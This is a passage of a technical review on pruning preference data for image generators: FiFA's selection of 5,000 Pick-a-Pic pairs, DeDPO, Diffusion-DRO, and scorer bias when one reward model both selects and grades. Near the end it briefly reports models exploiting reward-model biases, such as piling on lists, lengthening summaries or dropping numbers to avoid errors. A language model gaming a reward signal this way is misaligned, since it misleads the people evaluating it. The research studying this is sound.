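| Deng and colleagues | in the main Llama tests, not for Mistral, Qwen or iterative DPO | no, equal passes through the data | no | no |
| Djuhera and colleagues | no | no, equal passes through the data | no, fixed for each model | none reported |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | yes | no | no | three, averaged |
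| *Atla Selene Mini* | yes | yes, if both subsets had the same number of passes | not reported | none reported |

Qi and colleagues also included a random 10% subset alongside the full dataset. None of the studies in the table reports tuning both settings separately for the subset and the full dataset, so every claim that a subset beat the full data is open to doubt. In Deng and colleagues' own experiments, a modest reduction in the learning rate prevented a loss of more than ten points, whereas their 10% subsets beat the full dataset by 0.2 to 8 points with length control. The advantage over random subsets is much better supported, because both sides had the same size, number of steps and settings.

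## Can a few thousand image comparisons replace nearly a million?

The most extreme pruning result so far comes from image models. In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned SDXL, an open image generator, on 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. Human raters preferred the resulting model's images to those from a version trained on about 850,000 pairs. Pruning could also save more training time for image models than for text models, because a diffusion model must learn to remove noise at many different levels, which slows training on every pair.

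### How the web app produced so many similar pairs

After each click, the web app behind Pick-a-Pic kept the preferred picture and replaced the other with a new one. The user continued choosing until they changed the prompt, so one prompt could produce many pairs. The dataset's second version has only 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO*, or about 14 pairs per prompt. Pictures also repeat across pairs. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) count 959,040 pairs, presumably including ties, but only 1,029,802 different pictures. Two new pictures per pair would have given about 1.9 million.

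Kirstain and colleagues took precautions against careless labelling. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and could make at most 1,000 judgments at first, though the limit later rose. The researchers banned people who judged unreasonably fast, ran several copies of the app at once or generated explicit pictures. They acknowledge that some explicit prompts and careless clicks remained.

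When Yang and colleagues scored the pairs with PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, most margins were small. This may be because both pictures in a pair were generated from the same prompt by a small family of models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL. In low-margin pairs, the pictures often differ only in style. The app's replacement rule probably isn't the cause, because a picture kept for several rounds is usually better than average and is next compared with a random new one, which should widen the gap.

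PickScore's limits may also explain some of the small margins. It predicts users' choices only slightly better than human raters do, so if its scores are well calibrated, most of its margins must be small.

### How FiFA picks 5,000 pairs

The method that Yang and colleagues developed, FiFA, gives every pair a score with three parts and keeps the 5,000 pairs with the highest totals:

$$f = \big|r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big| + \alpha\, Q(x) + \gamma \log d_k(x)$$

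The first part is the absolute reward margin, which comes from PickScore for Pick-a-Pic. For HPDv2, another large dataset of image comparisons, the margin comes from HPSv2, a reward model trained on that dataset.

The second part, $Q(x)$, is GPT-3.5's rating of the prompt on a scale up to 10. Clearly written, moderately difficult prompts from which a model can learn a variety of concepts get high ratings, and explicit prompts get 0. For example, "BATMAN" got 3, while a prompt about a halfling riding a friendly spider got 9.

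The third part rewards variety. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and $d_k(x)$ is the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Unusual prompts are farther from their neighbours, so they score higher. FiFA measures these distances within the full dataset rather than the selected subset, because comparing all possible subsets is infeasible. A prompt with many near-copies therefore scores low even if none of the copies are selected. A separate rule allows at most five pairs per prompt and doubles that limit if the total falls short of 5,000.

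Yang and colleagues set both weights, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5. Suppose two pairs have equally unusual prompts. The first pair has a margin of 4 and a prompt rated 4, and the second has a margin of 2.5 and a prompt rated 8. The first two parts of the score add up to 4 + 2 = 6 for the first pair and 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 for the second, so the second ranks higher despite its smaller margin.

The theoretical argument for this selection comes from experimental design. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a picture's features, and let $\phi$ be the difference in features between the two pictures in a pair. A model can estimate the weights more accurately as the matrix $\sum \phi\phi^\top$ grows in every direction. Pairs with large margins tend to have large feature differences, and varied prompts provide differences in many directions.

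However, the theorem assumes that every observation is a numerical reward with noise of a fixed size, while Pick-a-Pic records only clicks. A click tells the model little if its outcome was almost certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that a click gives about the overall strength of a preference is proportional to

$$m^2\,\sigma(m)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin. This is zero at a margin of 0, peaks at about 2.4 and falls by more than half by 5. The theory for clicks therefore favours clear pairs over near-ties, but not the clearest pairs of all. In one test, removing the 10% of pairs with the largest margins before applying FiFA made the results significantly worse. That cut removes about 85,000 pairs, including most of those FiFA would pick, so it doesn't show whether the very largest margins are the best.

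### The comparison behind the 17%

The table shows average scores on prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test set. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) is an older, smaller image generator than SDXL. The aesthetic score is based on the picture alone, not the prompt.

| Model | Training pairs | GPU-hours | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | none | – | 20.82 | 26.26 | 5.32 |
| SD1.5 | about 850,000 | 56.2 | 21.19 | 26.37 | 5.42 |
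| SD1.5 | 5,000 from FiFA | 13.6 | 21.64 | 26.95 | 5.52 |
| SDXL | none | – | 22.23 | 26.85 | 5.83 |
| SDXL | about 850,000 | 1,760.4 | 22.73 | 27.32 | 5.82 |
| SDXL | 5,000 from FiFA | 18.3 | 22.76 | 27.42 | 5.89 |

Yang and colleagues describe the subset as less than 0.5% of the data, though 5,000 out of 850,000 is closer to 0.6%. For SDXL, FiFA needed about 1% of the computing time, including the time to score the pairs. The 1,760 hours for training on the full data are an estimate. The researchers used a public checkpoint for that model, so they timed the first 20 steps of such a run and scaled up to 1,000. The FiFA run took 100 steps. Most of the time saved therefore comes from training for fewer steps, and 100 steps on 5,000 random pairs would take just as little time.

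For the human evaluation, the researchers took 400 prompts from a public benchmark, 100 each for photos, paintings, anime and concept art. Three raters per prompt compared a picture from the FiFA version of SDXL with one from the public checkpoint. Overall, they preferred the FiFA picture 54.8% of the time and the other 37.0%, with the rest ties. The reported 17% is the gap between these figures in percentage points. The gap was similar when raters judged only the look of the picture (17 points) or only how well it matched the prompt (15 points). With 400 prompts, chance is very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

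This difference barely showed in the automatic scores. On the full benchmark, the FiFA version of SDXL had an average PickScore of 23.17, compared with 23.10 for the public checkpoint. Under the conversion that Yang and colleagues use in another experiment, that gap predicts that people would prefer FiFA's pictures about 52% of the time. The raters preferred them 60% of the time, excluding ties, so the human result is hard to dismiss as a side effect of selecting pairs with PickScore. But the two models also came from different training runs, and the human test had no model trained on random pairs, so the test can't show how much of the preference is due to the selection.

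The tests with SD1.5 do include that control, and FiFA reached a higher PickScore than 5,000 random pairs did. It also beat selecting pairs by DPO loss, by the score of the chosen picture alone, or with a standard method for finding a representative subset. The margin mattered most. Picking pairs with small margins gave the worst result, and picking by prompt quality or variety alone had no particular effect, though adding these two terms to the margin improved PickScore slightly. Performance rose as the subset grew to 5,000 pairs and then declined.

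The choice of scorer also influenced what the model learned. When Yang and colleagues used HPSv2 to select 5,000 pairs from HPDv2, SDXL's HPSv2 score on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts rose from 26.85 to 27.26, while its PickScore dropped slightly, from 22.28 to 22.24. Pham and colleagues, who use PickScore to select 5,000 pairs from each of their datasets, acknowledge that using it to grade the results as well may be circular.

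FiFA doesn't make the other pairs unnecessary either. Its selection depends on PickScore, which was trained on 583,747 examples from the first version of Pick-a-Pic. That training took less than an hour on eight GPUs, so reusing the labels takes little compute, but someone had to collect them. The 5,000 pairs replace the full dataset only in fine-tuning, which is the last step and uses the most compute.

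### What large margins do to the prompts

Selecting by margin alone made the prompts worse. In the table, the FiFA rows increase the weight of one term at a time, with the other set to zero. Word entropy measures how varied the vocabulary is.

| Pairs | Prompt quality (0 to 10) | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 6.81 | 8.05 |
| Largest margins only | 5.71 | 7.18 |
| FiFA, weight 0.1 | 6.55 | 7.37 |
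| FiFA, weight 0.5 | 7.84 | 7.46 |
| FiFA, weight 1.0 | 8.30 | 7.56 |

The fall in quality must come from the selection, since a random subset would have about the same average as the full dataset. Explicit prompts get a rating of 0, so an increase of about 15 percentage points in their share would be enough to explain the fall. The fall in word entropy is harder to interpret because any sample of 5,000 pairs contains fewer different words than 850,000 pairs, and the table has no random subset for comparison. But a measure of how much the prompts differ in meaning rose from 0.56 to 0.63.

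Variety can still matter for training. FiFA did worse without its variety term on a dataset that Yang and colleagues built from prompts that were very similar or appeared more than 20 times. A model trained without the term also had more trouble drawing a raccoon in the style of Van Gogh or abstract cubism.

To test for harmful output, the researchers generated 200 pictures for each of three prompts: "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl". Three of the researchers labelled each picture as harmful or not by majority vote, based mostly on nudity and vulgarity. Training on the full dataset increased the rate of harmful pictures by at least 30% for every prompt. The FiFA model's rate was less than half that of the full-data model, and lower than the original model's. Three prompts about women are a narrow test, and the labellers had an interest in the result. The improvement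 may also have little to do with margins, since training on the full dataset without the prompts that GPT-3.5 rated 0 might have worked as well, with no need for a reward model.

### Did FiFA keep mislabelled pairs?

FiFA selects pairs by absolute margin, so it can keep pairs in which the user chose the picture that PickScore scored much lower. Yang and colleagues don't count these pairs, but we can roughly estimate their number. If PickScore's probabilities are accurate, users choose the lower-scored picture in 12% of pairs with an absolute margin of 2, 5% with a margin of 3 and 0.7% with a margin of 5. If the selected pairs had margins of about 3, roughly 240 of the 5,000 labels would contradict PickScore. That is far fewer than in a random sample, but these are also the labels that are most clearly wrong by PickScore's scores.

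The training curves suggest that most of the selected labels were consistent. The model's implicit reward matched more and more of them as training continued, while the loss on the full dataset hardly settled. This is weak evidence, because the SD1.5 run went through the 5,000 pairs about 26 times, enough to memorise some wrong labels.

Another experiment used a version of conservative DPO that uses PickScore to estimate the chance that each pair is mislabeled, instead of assuming a fixed rate, so a strongly negative margin almost completely reverses the label. FiFA still beat the other selections, so its advantage doesn't depend on how the loss treats contradicted labels. Repeating the selection with signed margins would show how much the contradicted pairs hurt performance, and would take only one more short run.

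### Better comparisons or better pictures?

A large margin may mean that one picture matches the prompt much better, or that a strong generator made one picture and a weak generator made the other. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Users also usually preferred pictures made with a high guidance scale, the setting that controls how closely a generator follows the prompt. Choosing pairs by margin may therefore select winning pictures from the best generators and settings, and a weaker model could improve just by imitating them.

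This would fit the difference between the two models in FiFA's results. Training on FiFA's selected pairs instead of the full dataset raised the PickScore of the older SD1.5 by 0.45 but that of SDXL by only 0.03. SDXL had less to gain from imitation, since SDXL variants had generated some of the pictures. But its training run was also much shorter, with fewer than three passes through the selected pairs.

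Wu and colleagues provide stronger evidence by leaving out the comparisons. They scored every picture in Pick-a-Pic v2 with HPSv2 and kept the best 500, whether or not users had preferred them. They then trained SD1.5 on these pictures in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the pictures. Their own method, Diffusion-DRO, also pushes the model away from the pictures it currently generates, which take the place of the rejected pictures. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and ImageReward is another reward model.

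| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.68 | 5.93 | 0.337 | 0.18 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the full dataset | 21.00 | 5.96 | 0.343 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning on 500 pictures | 21.24 | 6.34 | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning on 500 pictures, then Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 6.35 | 0.333 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion-DRO on 500 pictures | 21.52 | 6.40 | 0.339 | 0.85 |

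A model fine-tuned to imitate 500 good pictures did better on three of these four scores than one trained on the full set of comparisons. Training it on the comparisons afterward added little. The fine-tuned model has a small unfair advantage, because Wu and colleagues picked the version with the best PickScore on the test prompts. It also followed prompts less closely than the original model, according to the CLIP score, so imitating good pictures doesn't replace everything a model can learn from comparisons.

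The human evidence is more limited. In a study with 60 prompts and 35 responses per prompt, most raters preferred Diffusion-DRO to the original SD1.5 on 75% of the prompts. Most raters preferred it to the model that was fine-tuned and then trained with Diffusion-DPO on 57% of the prompts (34 of 60), which could easily be chance.

Yang and colleagues found that selecting pairs by the score of the chosen picture did worse than FiFA. This result shows that DPO needs a contrast between the two pictures, not that the quality of the chosen one is unimportant. DPO learns from the difference between the pictures, so if both are excellent, the model learns little about what makes them excellent.

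A cleaner test would build two subsets whose chosen pictures have the same scores, one with weak rejected pictures and one with good ones. If the two trained models were about equally good, the quality of the chosen pictures would explain the gain. A third subset could contain only large-margin pairs in which the same generator made both pictures, to check whether the model learns more than which generator is best.

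### Photographs in place of comparisons

In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that even the preferred pictures in Pick-a-Pic v2 often have visible flaws. They therefore used professional photographs from HPDv3, a newer dataset that Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe in *HPSv3*.

They started with 25,096 photographs and kept the 10,475 most colourful. An older image model then redrew the most eye-catching part of each photograph, usually badly, and each original was paired with its redrawn version as the chosen picture. They dropped pairs with barely visible damage, which left 4,041, and kept the 512 whose originals had the highest PickScore. They trained first with Diffusion-DRO on the photographs, then with Diffusion-DPO on the pairs. The table shows the results for SD1.5. HPSv3 is the reward model trained on HPDv3, and DeQA measures technical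 image quality.

| Training data | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2, 851,000 pairs, Diffusion-DPO | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| Photographs, no filters | 20.88 | 0.22 | 6.91 | 3.94 |
| Photographs, top 512 only | 21.05 | 0.32 | 7.25 | 3.96 |
| Photographs, all three filters | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 pictures, same method | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
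| Popular AI pictures from Civitai, same method | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains grow gradually with curation but don't require it. This is true of HPSv3 and DeQA, where the unfiltered photographs produced most of the improvement. For ImageReward, they produced only about a quarter of it. Ma and colleagues had selected even the "unfiltered" photographs from the top 10% of each category by an automatic aesthetic score, so much of the curation had already happened.

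The last two rows weaken the case for using photographs in particular. With the same method, generated pictures from Civitai, a site where users share AI images, beat the photographs on every score. Pictures from Pick-a-Pic beat them on every score except technical quality. Pick-a-Pic evidently contains enough good pictures to improve SD1.5 a lot, and training on all its comparisons makes poor use of them.

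The age of the pictures matters more for a newer generator. Chen and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the full Pick-a-Pic v2. The model's PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.70, but its DeQA score fell from 4.09 to 3.96. Training on the 512 photograph pairs raised both scores, to 22.80 and 4.26. A model trained on pictures worse than its own can learn users' tastes but also pick up some of the pictures' flaws.

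### Where the full datasets still do well

Much of the work on image preferences still uses all of Pick-a-Pic v2 and improves the training method. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) modifies Diffusion-DPO and trains on about 900,000 pairs. This raised the win rate over the original SDXL from 65.1% to 69.3% on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, averaged over five automatic scores. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) makes use of the repetition by grouping the pictures for each prompt into a list with reward scores, so the model learns from several pictures at once.

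Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, fine-tune a model lightly on the full dataset, then exaggerate the difference between its predictions and the original model's at every step of image generation. Averaged over six scores and two sets of prompts, this method beat the original SDXL 70.3% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the public Diffusion-DPO checkpoint. FiFA's human test also used a public Diffusion-DPO checkpoint to represent training on the full data, so a better training method might have closed some of the gap without discarding any pairs.

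HPDv3 addresses several of Pick-a-Pic's weaknesses. It has 1.17 million comparisons and includes pictures from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Each pair was judged by 9 to 19 annotators, except for 331,955 pictures from Midjourney, which came with their users' own choices. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Average annotator agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2. Ma and colleagues then trained HPSv3 only on annotated pairs with more than 95% confidence in the label. This is also pruning, but it relies on repeated human judgments, whereas FiFA relies on a reward model.

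Jiang and colleagues trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on all of HPDv3 and on a subset chosen for high image quality. The full dataset gave better results on all six scores, including 0.918 against 0.823 on ImageReward. It also did better with their basic method, while results were evenly split for a variant that trains separate models on the chosen and rejected pictures. They attribute part of the advantage to the larger number of pairs. HPDv3's cleaner labels may be another reason, because they leave a filter fewer errors to remove. FiFA's rule could still work better on HPDv3 than this one did, because the subset was selected for image quality rather than large margins.

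## What goes wrong when the same model selects the data and grades the result?

FiFA used PickScore both to choose its 5,000 image pairs and to help evaluate the finished model. Human raters also preferred the result, but many pruning studies have no such check. Grading with the scorer that selected the data can make an improvement look larger than it is, because the model learns the scorer's errors from the selected data and then gets higher scores for repeating them.

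### How errors turn into apparent improvement

A score is the sum of an output's quality $q$ and the scorer's bias $b$, meaning points for features that people don't care about:

$$s = q + b$$

Suppose the salt answer to the wine stain question is a numbered list, and the reward model adds half a point to any list's score. Then only 0.7 of the salt answer's 1.2-point lead over the dry-cleaner answer reflects quality.

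A researcher who keeps the pairs with the largest margins selects for both parts at once. The mixture depends on how widely each part varies. If the gaps in quality and in bias are independent and follow normal distributions around zero, the expected quality gap of a pair with margin $m$ is

$$E[\Delta q \mid m] = \frac{\text{Var}(\Delta q)}{\text{Var}(\Delta q) + \text{Var}(\Delta b)}\; m$$

If quality gaps have a variance of 4 and bias gaps a variance of 1, a pair with a margin of 5 has an expected quality gap of 4 and an expected bias gap of 1. If the variances are equal, the expected quality gap is only 2.5.

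A preference pair doesn't show why one output won, so fine-tuning teaches the model both to write better answers and to use more lists. When the reward model that selected the data also grades the new answers, the increase in score combines both effects.

Using a random subset of the same size as a control doesn't correct for the scorer's bias here. Suppose both variances are 4 and people label every pair correctly. Random pairs then have an average quality gap of 1.6 and an average bias gap of zero, because the labellers ignore the biased features. The selected pairs have an average quality gap of 2.5, so the real advantage of selection is 0.9. But the selecting scorer's average margins are 5 for the selected pairs and 1.6 for the random ones, an advantage of 3.4, which is nearly four times the real one.

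Extreme margins may be even less reliable than the normal distribution implies. Suppose the bias variance is 1 for most pairs but 25 for one pair in a hundred, perhaps because the scorer never saw that kind of text in training. At a margin of 5, the expected quality gap is still about 3.9. At a margin of 10, however, the pair is probably one of the rare high-variance ones, and the expected quality gap falls to about 1.8. Keeping only the largest margins would then select worse pairs than a more moderate rule.

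### Nine scorers that each select and grade

The most direct test comes from image inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing region of a picture. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, to generate 16 candidates for every prompt and masked picture. For each of nine public scorers, they built a separate training set from the candidates it scored highest and lowest. They then trained the models with DPO on each set and graded every result with all nine scorers and GPT-4.

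This experiment selects among newly generated pictures instead of pruning human labels, but the selection pressure is similar. The best and worst of 16 random draws are about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average. Among two-picture pairs, the 0.6% with the largest absolute margins, roughly the share that FiFA keeps, have an average gap of about 4.3 standard deviations.

The table shows some of the results on BrushBench, one of two test sets. GPT-4 graded each picture out of 100 for its looks, its structure and how well it matched the prompt.

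| Who built the training pairs | BrushNet: PickScore | BrushNet: HPSv2 | BrushNet: GPT-4 | FLUX.1 Fill: PickScore | FLUX.1 Fill: HPSv2 | FLUX.1 Fill: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.133 | 27.509 | 79.4 | 22.327 | 27.476 | 83.9 |
| Chance | 22.130 | 27.501 | 79.2 | 22.328 | 27.475 | 83.5 |
| PickScore | **22.254** | 27.322 | **82.7** | 22.341 | 27.530 | 84.2 |
| HPSv2 | 22.137 | **27.818** | 79.9 | **22.356** | **27.605** | **84.7** |
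| All nine scorers | 22.229 | 27.797 | 82.2 | 22.346 | 27.560 | 84.6 |

On BrushNet, the data that PickScore selected raised the PickScore from 22.133 to 22.254 and lowered the HPSv2 score from 27.509 to 27.322. The data that HPSv2 selected raised the HPSv2 score by a large amount and the PickScore by almost nothing. Training on random pairs barely moved either score, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who graded the results with only one of the two models would have concluded that the same model selects better data.

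GPT-4 gave its highest grade to the BrushNet model trained on PickScore's data, so the drop in HPSv2 doesn't prove that the data made the model worse. Shen and colleagues also had volunteers compare 500 pairs of results. GPT-4 matched the volunteers' choices on 86% of the pairs, HPSv2 on 82% and PickScore on 80%. GPT-4 is therefore the best available judge here, but only by a small margin.

Whether a scorer's bias does harm depends partly on the model that learns it. Judging by sample pictures, HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright light, vivid colours and busy compositions, while PickScore has nearly the opposite bias, towards dim light, muted colours and simple compositions. Training on HPSv2's data made BrushNet's already vivid pictures garish, but the same bias improved the plain pictures that FLUX.1 Fill produces.

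On FLUX.1 Fill, PickScore gave a higher score to the model trained on HPSv2's data than to the model trained on PickScore's own data. Results like this were common. Across both models and both test sets, a scorer's own data came first among the nine single-scorer datasets in only 10 of 36 comparisons. That is still more than the four expected by chance, and eight of the ten were on BrushNet. The risk of grading with the selecting scorer therefore varies in size between set-ups, and a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

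Some scorers selected data that didn't even raise their own scores. VQAScore, which uses a vision model to check whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, selected data that lowered BrushNet's VQAScore from 9.060 to 9.038. Self-grading is therefore useful as a check, because if a scorer's selections don't raise its own score, something is wrong with the scorer or the training.

### When several scorers share a bias

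The data HPSv2 selected also did well on most other scorers' scales, which could mean that HPSv2 is an excellent judge or that the scorers share biases. Shen and colleagues found evidence for shared biases when they scaled up the data. As they added candidates per prompt or training pairs, results from HPSv2's selections kept improving on four scorers, three of which had played no part in the selection, but GPT-4's grades eventually got much worse. Checking the model with only those three held-out scorers would have missed the problem.

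Averaging several scorers reduces only the biases they don't share. Suppose quality gaps and each scorer's bias gaps all have a variance of 4. If one scorer gives a margin of 5, the expected quality gap is 2.5. If nine scorers with independent biases give an average margin of 5, the bias variance drops to 0.44 and the expected gap rises to 4.5. But if each pair of biases has a correlation of 0.5, the variance drops only to 2.2 and the expected gap is 3.2. Adding more scorers of the same kind could not raise it above about 3.3.

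The ensemble ranked each candidate by its average rank across the nine scorers, which also avoids the problem of scores in different units. GPT-4 placed the ensemble's data first or second in three of four comparisons. The ensemble never did much better than the best single scorer, but it came close on both inpainting models. Choosing the best single scorer would have required knowing in advance that PickScore suits BrushNet and HPSv2 suits FLUX.1 Fill.

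Public scorers also ranked the ensemble first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons on BrushNet, but those scorers were all members of the ensemble, so this is again self-grading. Volunteers preferred the ensemble-trained models to older inpainting models but didn't compare them with models trained on a single scorer's data, so the evidence that averaging helps comes from GPT-4's grades.

### A pool chosen by PickScore

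The DeDPO method is a useful case because its developers, Pham and colleagues, discuss the overlap openly and test for it. They kept the 5,000 pairs that PickScore ranked highest in each of two datasets, Pick-a-Pic v2 and HPDv2. To use fewer human labels, they kept the original labels on 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, label the other 3,750.

Qwen2.5-VL makes systematic mistakes, such as tending to put too little weight on photographic realism. DeDPO first computes the loss with Qwen's labels on all 5,000 pairs. It then uses the 1,250 human-labelled pairs to measure how much the loss changes when human labels replace Qwen's, and adds this difference as a correction. On average, the result equals the loss computed with human labels on all 5,000 pairs, however poor Qwen's labels are.

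The researchers graded the models with PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward. For SDXL trained on the Pick-a-Pic pool, the PickScore was 22.61 with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, 22.83 with DeDPO, and 22.84 with DPO on all 5,000 human labels.

Pham and colleagues also added more pairs to the Pick-a-Pic pool, working down the PickScore ranking. The PickScore of ordinary DPO peaked with 8,800 Qwen-labelled pairs and then fell. DeDPO improved slightly up to 38,800 pairs but had declined somewhat by 98,800. DPO with only human labels also got worse as the pool grew from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs. They attribute the decline to low-quality pairs.

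That may be right, but the calculation above predicts that PickScore would fall even if the lower-ranked pairs were no worse. Those pairs have less of what PickScore rewards, so adding them dilutes the bias along with the quality. The decline would be much better evidence that the lower-ranked pairs are worse if it also appeared in HPSv3 scores or human ratings.

### What the defence settles

Pham and colleagues give three reasons why the overlap doesn't undermine their results. PickScore chose the pairs but did not label them. The test used separate prompts and newly generated pictures. And every method trained on the same pool, so the pool can't explain why one method beat another.

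The argument about labels is the weakest. If PickScore selects pairs with large margins, people will usually have chosen the picture that PickScore scores higher. The chosen pictures then reflect PickScore's bias on average, even though people made every label. Using separate prompts rules out memorised test pictures, but a bias toward muted colours carries over to new prompts.

Using a shared pool protects the comparison between methods well, but not completely. DeDPO pulls the model away from Qwen's labels and towards the human ones. Because the pool was selected with PickScore, its human labels probably match PickScore unusually well, so DeDPO may also pull the model towards PickScore.

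To test this possibility, the researchers repeated the training on 5,000 random pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. The table shows the PickScores at a resolution of 512 pixels for SD1.5 and PixArt-Σ, an image generator with a different architecture.

| Model and pool | Mixed labels, ordinary DPO | Mixed labels, DeDPO | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, selected by PickScore | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
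| SD1.5, random | 21.69 | 21.75 | 21.75 |
| PixArt-Σ, selected by PickScore | 22.66 | 22.72 | 22.75 |
| PixArt-Σ, random | 22.57 | 22.58 | 22.67 |

DeDPO still beat ordinary DPO on the random pools, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the selection. But its PickScore advantage shrank from 0.20 to 0.06 for SD1.5 and from 0.06 to 0.01 for PixArt-Σ. We would expect this if part of the advantage came from PickScore's bias, although a cleaner pool could also make the correction more effective.

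The ImageReward results support the method more strongly. On the random pools, DeDPO's pictures scored highest among the compared methods on about 29% of the prompts, and ordinary DPO's did so on 22% to 23%.

None of this shows that the selection helped. Training SD1.5 on human labels gave a PickScore of 21.88 with the selected pool and 21.75 with the random one, but the selected pool was itself chosen using PickScore. The ImageReward figures can't replace this comparison because they only count wins among methods within the same pool. HPSv3 scores for the random pools would have been easy to add.

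The human test has the same limit. For each comparison, about 20 raters judged around 800 pairs of pictures without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred DeDPO to ordinary DPO trained on the same mixed labels 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% of the time for visual quality. They preferred the model trained entirely on human labels to DeDPO 54.0% of the time. These results confirm that the correction works and that more human labels still help a little. But all three models had trained on pairs selected by PickScore, so the raters never saw pictures from a model trained on random pairs.

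HPSv3 also overlaps with the Qwen2.5-VL labeller, though less obviously, because it is built on Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the same series. This overlap probably works against DeDPO, since ordinary DPO treats Qwen's labels as correct. DeDPO's lead on HPSv3 is therefore somewhat more convincing than its lead on PickScore.

### Scorers trained on the same labels or the same model

Two separate scorers can still have much the same bias. If both learned from the same human labels, any mistake that most of the labellers made will appear in both. Suppose quality and bias vary equally, and the grader's bias has a correlation of 0.6 with the selecting scorer's. If the selecting scorer gives a pair a margin of 5, the quality gap is on average 2.5, and the grader will on average give the pair a margin of 4.0. That is 60% too high, though closer than the 5 that self-grading would give.

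Eisenstein and colleagues saw the effect when they used their reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. They graded the results with a much larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a prompted language model that had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2's grades showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse. The larger reward model missed some of the damage, although it was more accurate than the reward models used in training.

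The researchers also found habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers contained lists. After training with an ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers did. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward models scored only factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

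Pruning should have milder effects than reinforcement learning because it can only select from existing answers, while reinforcement learning lets the model search for whatever a scorer overrates. Still, a large dataset contains plenty of lists and long answers, which a scorer may overrate.

The pre-trained model underneath a scorer also matters. *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to the RewardBench test, examined whether reward models favour text from the model they were built on. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models based on Llama, Qwen and Tulu, an open model family that the Allen Institute for AI derived from Llama. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers compared the ranks they gave to each model's answers.

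Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from its family, slightly higher than other reward models did. Because all the reward models saw the same text, comparing their ranks cancels out real differences in quality. The pattern held for both preference datasets that the researchers used for training. The data also had an effect, as reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers from Tulu, favoured Tulu's answers more.

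If one Llama-based reward model selects the data and another grades a fine-tuned Llama model, their shared bias toward Llama-like text affects both the selection and the grade. The effect in *RewardBench 2* is small, but many of the gains reported in papers on pruning are also small.

Using unrelated models for every role isn't a good solution either, because training may benefit from a scorer related to the model. When Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model by reinforcement learning, reward models built on Tulu and trained on similar prompts raised its average score on nine tests from 54.1 to about 60. Reward models built on Llama's own chat model did better on the benchmark itself but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. It is unknown whether a related scorer also helps when selecting pairs, but the grader can be unrelated either way.

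### Judges related to the source of the data

Language-model judges have a similar problem when the training data came from the judge itself or a closely related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, to imitate each set of answers. All three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

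The researchers measured how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. For each student, they calculated the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under the two students' teachers. They then averaged this percentage over both students. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

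With Mistral students, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, which corresponds to a win rate of about 62% under a student's own teacher and 38% under the other. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. The score only measures differences between judges, so GPT-4o and Llama could share a bias and still score near zero. If both favoured the same style, neither student would gain from having its own teacher as the judge.

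Using a related judge instead of the same model reduced the leakage, but not always by much:

| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
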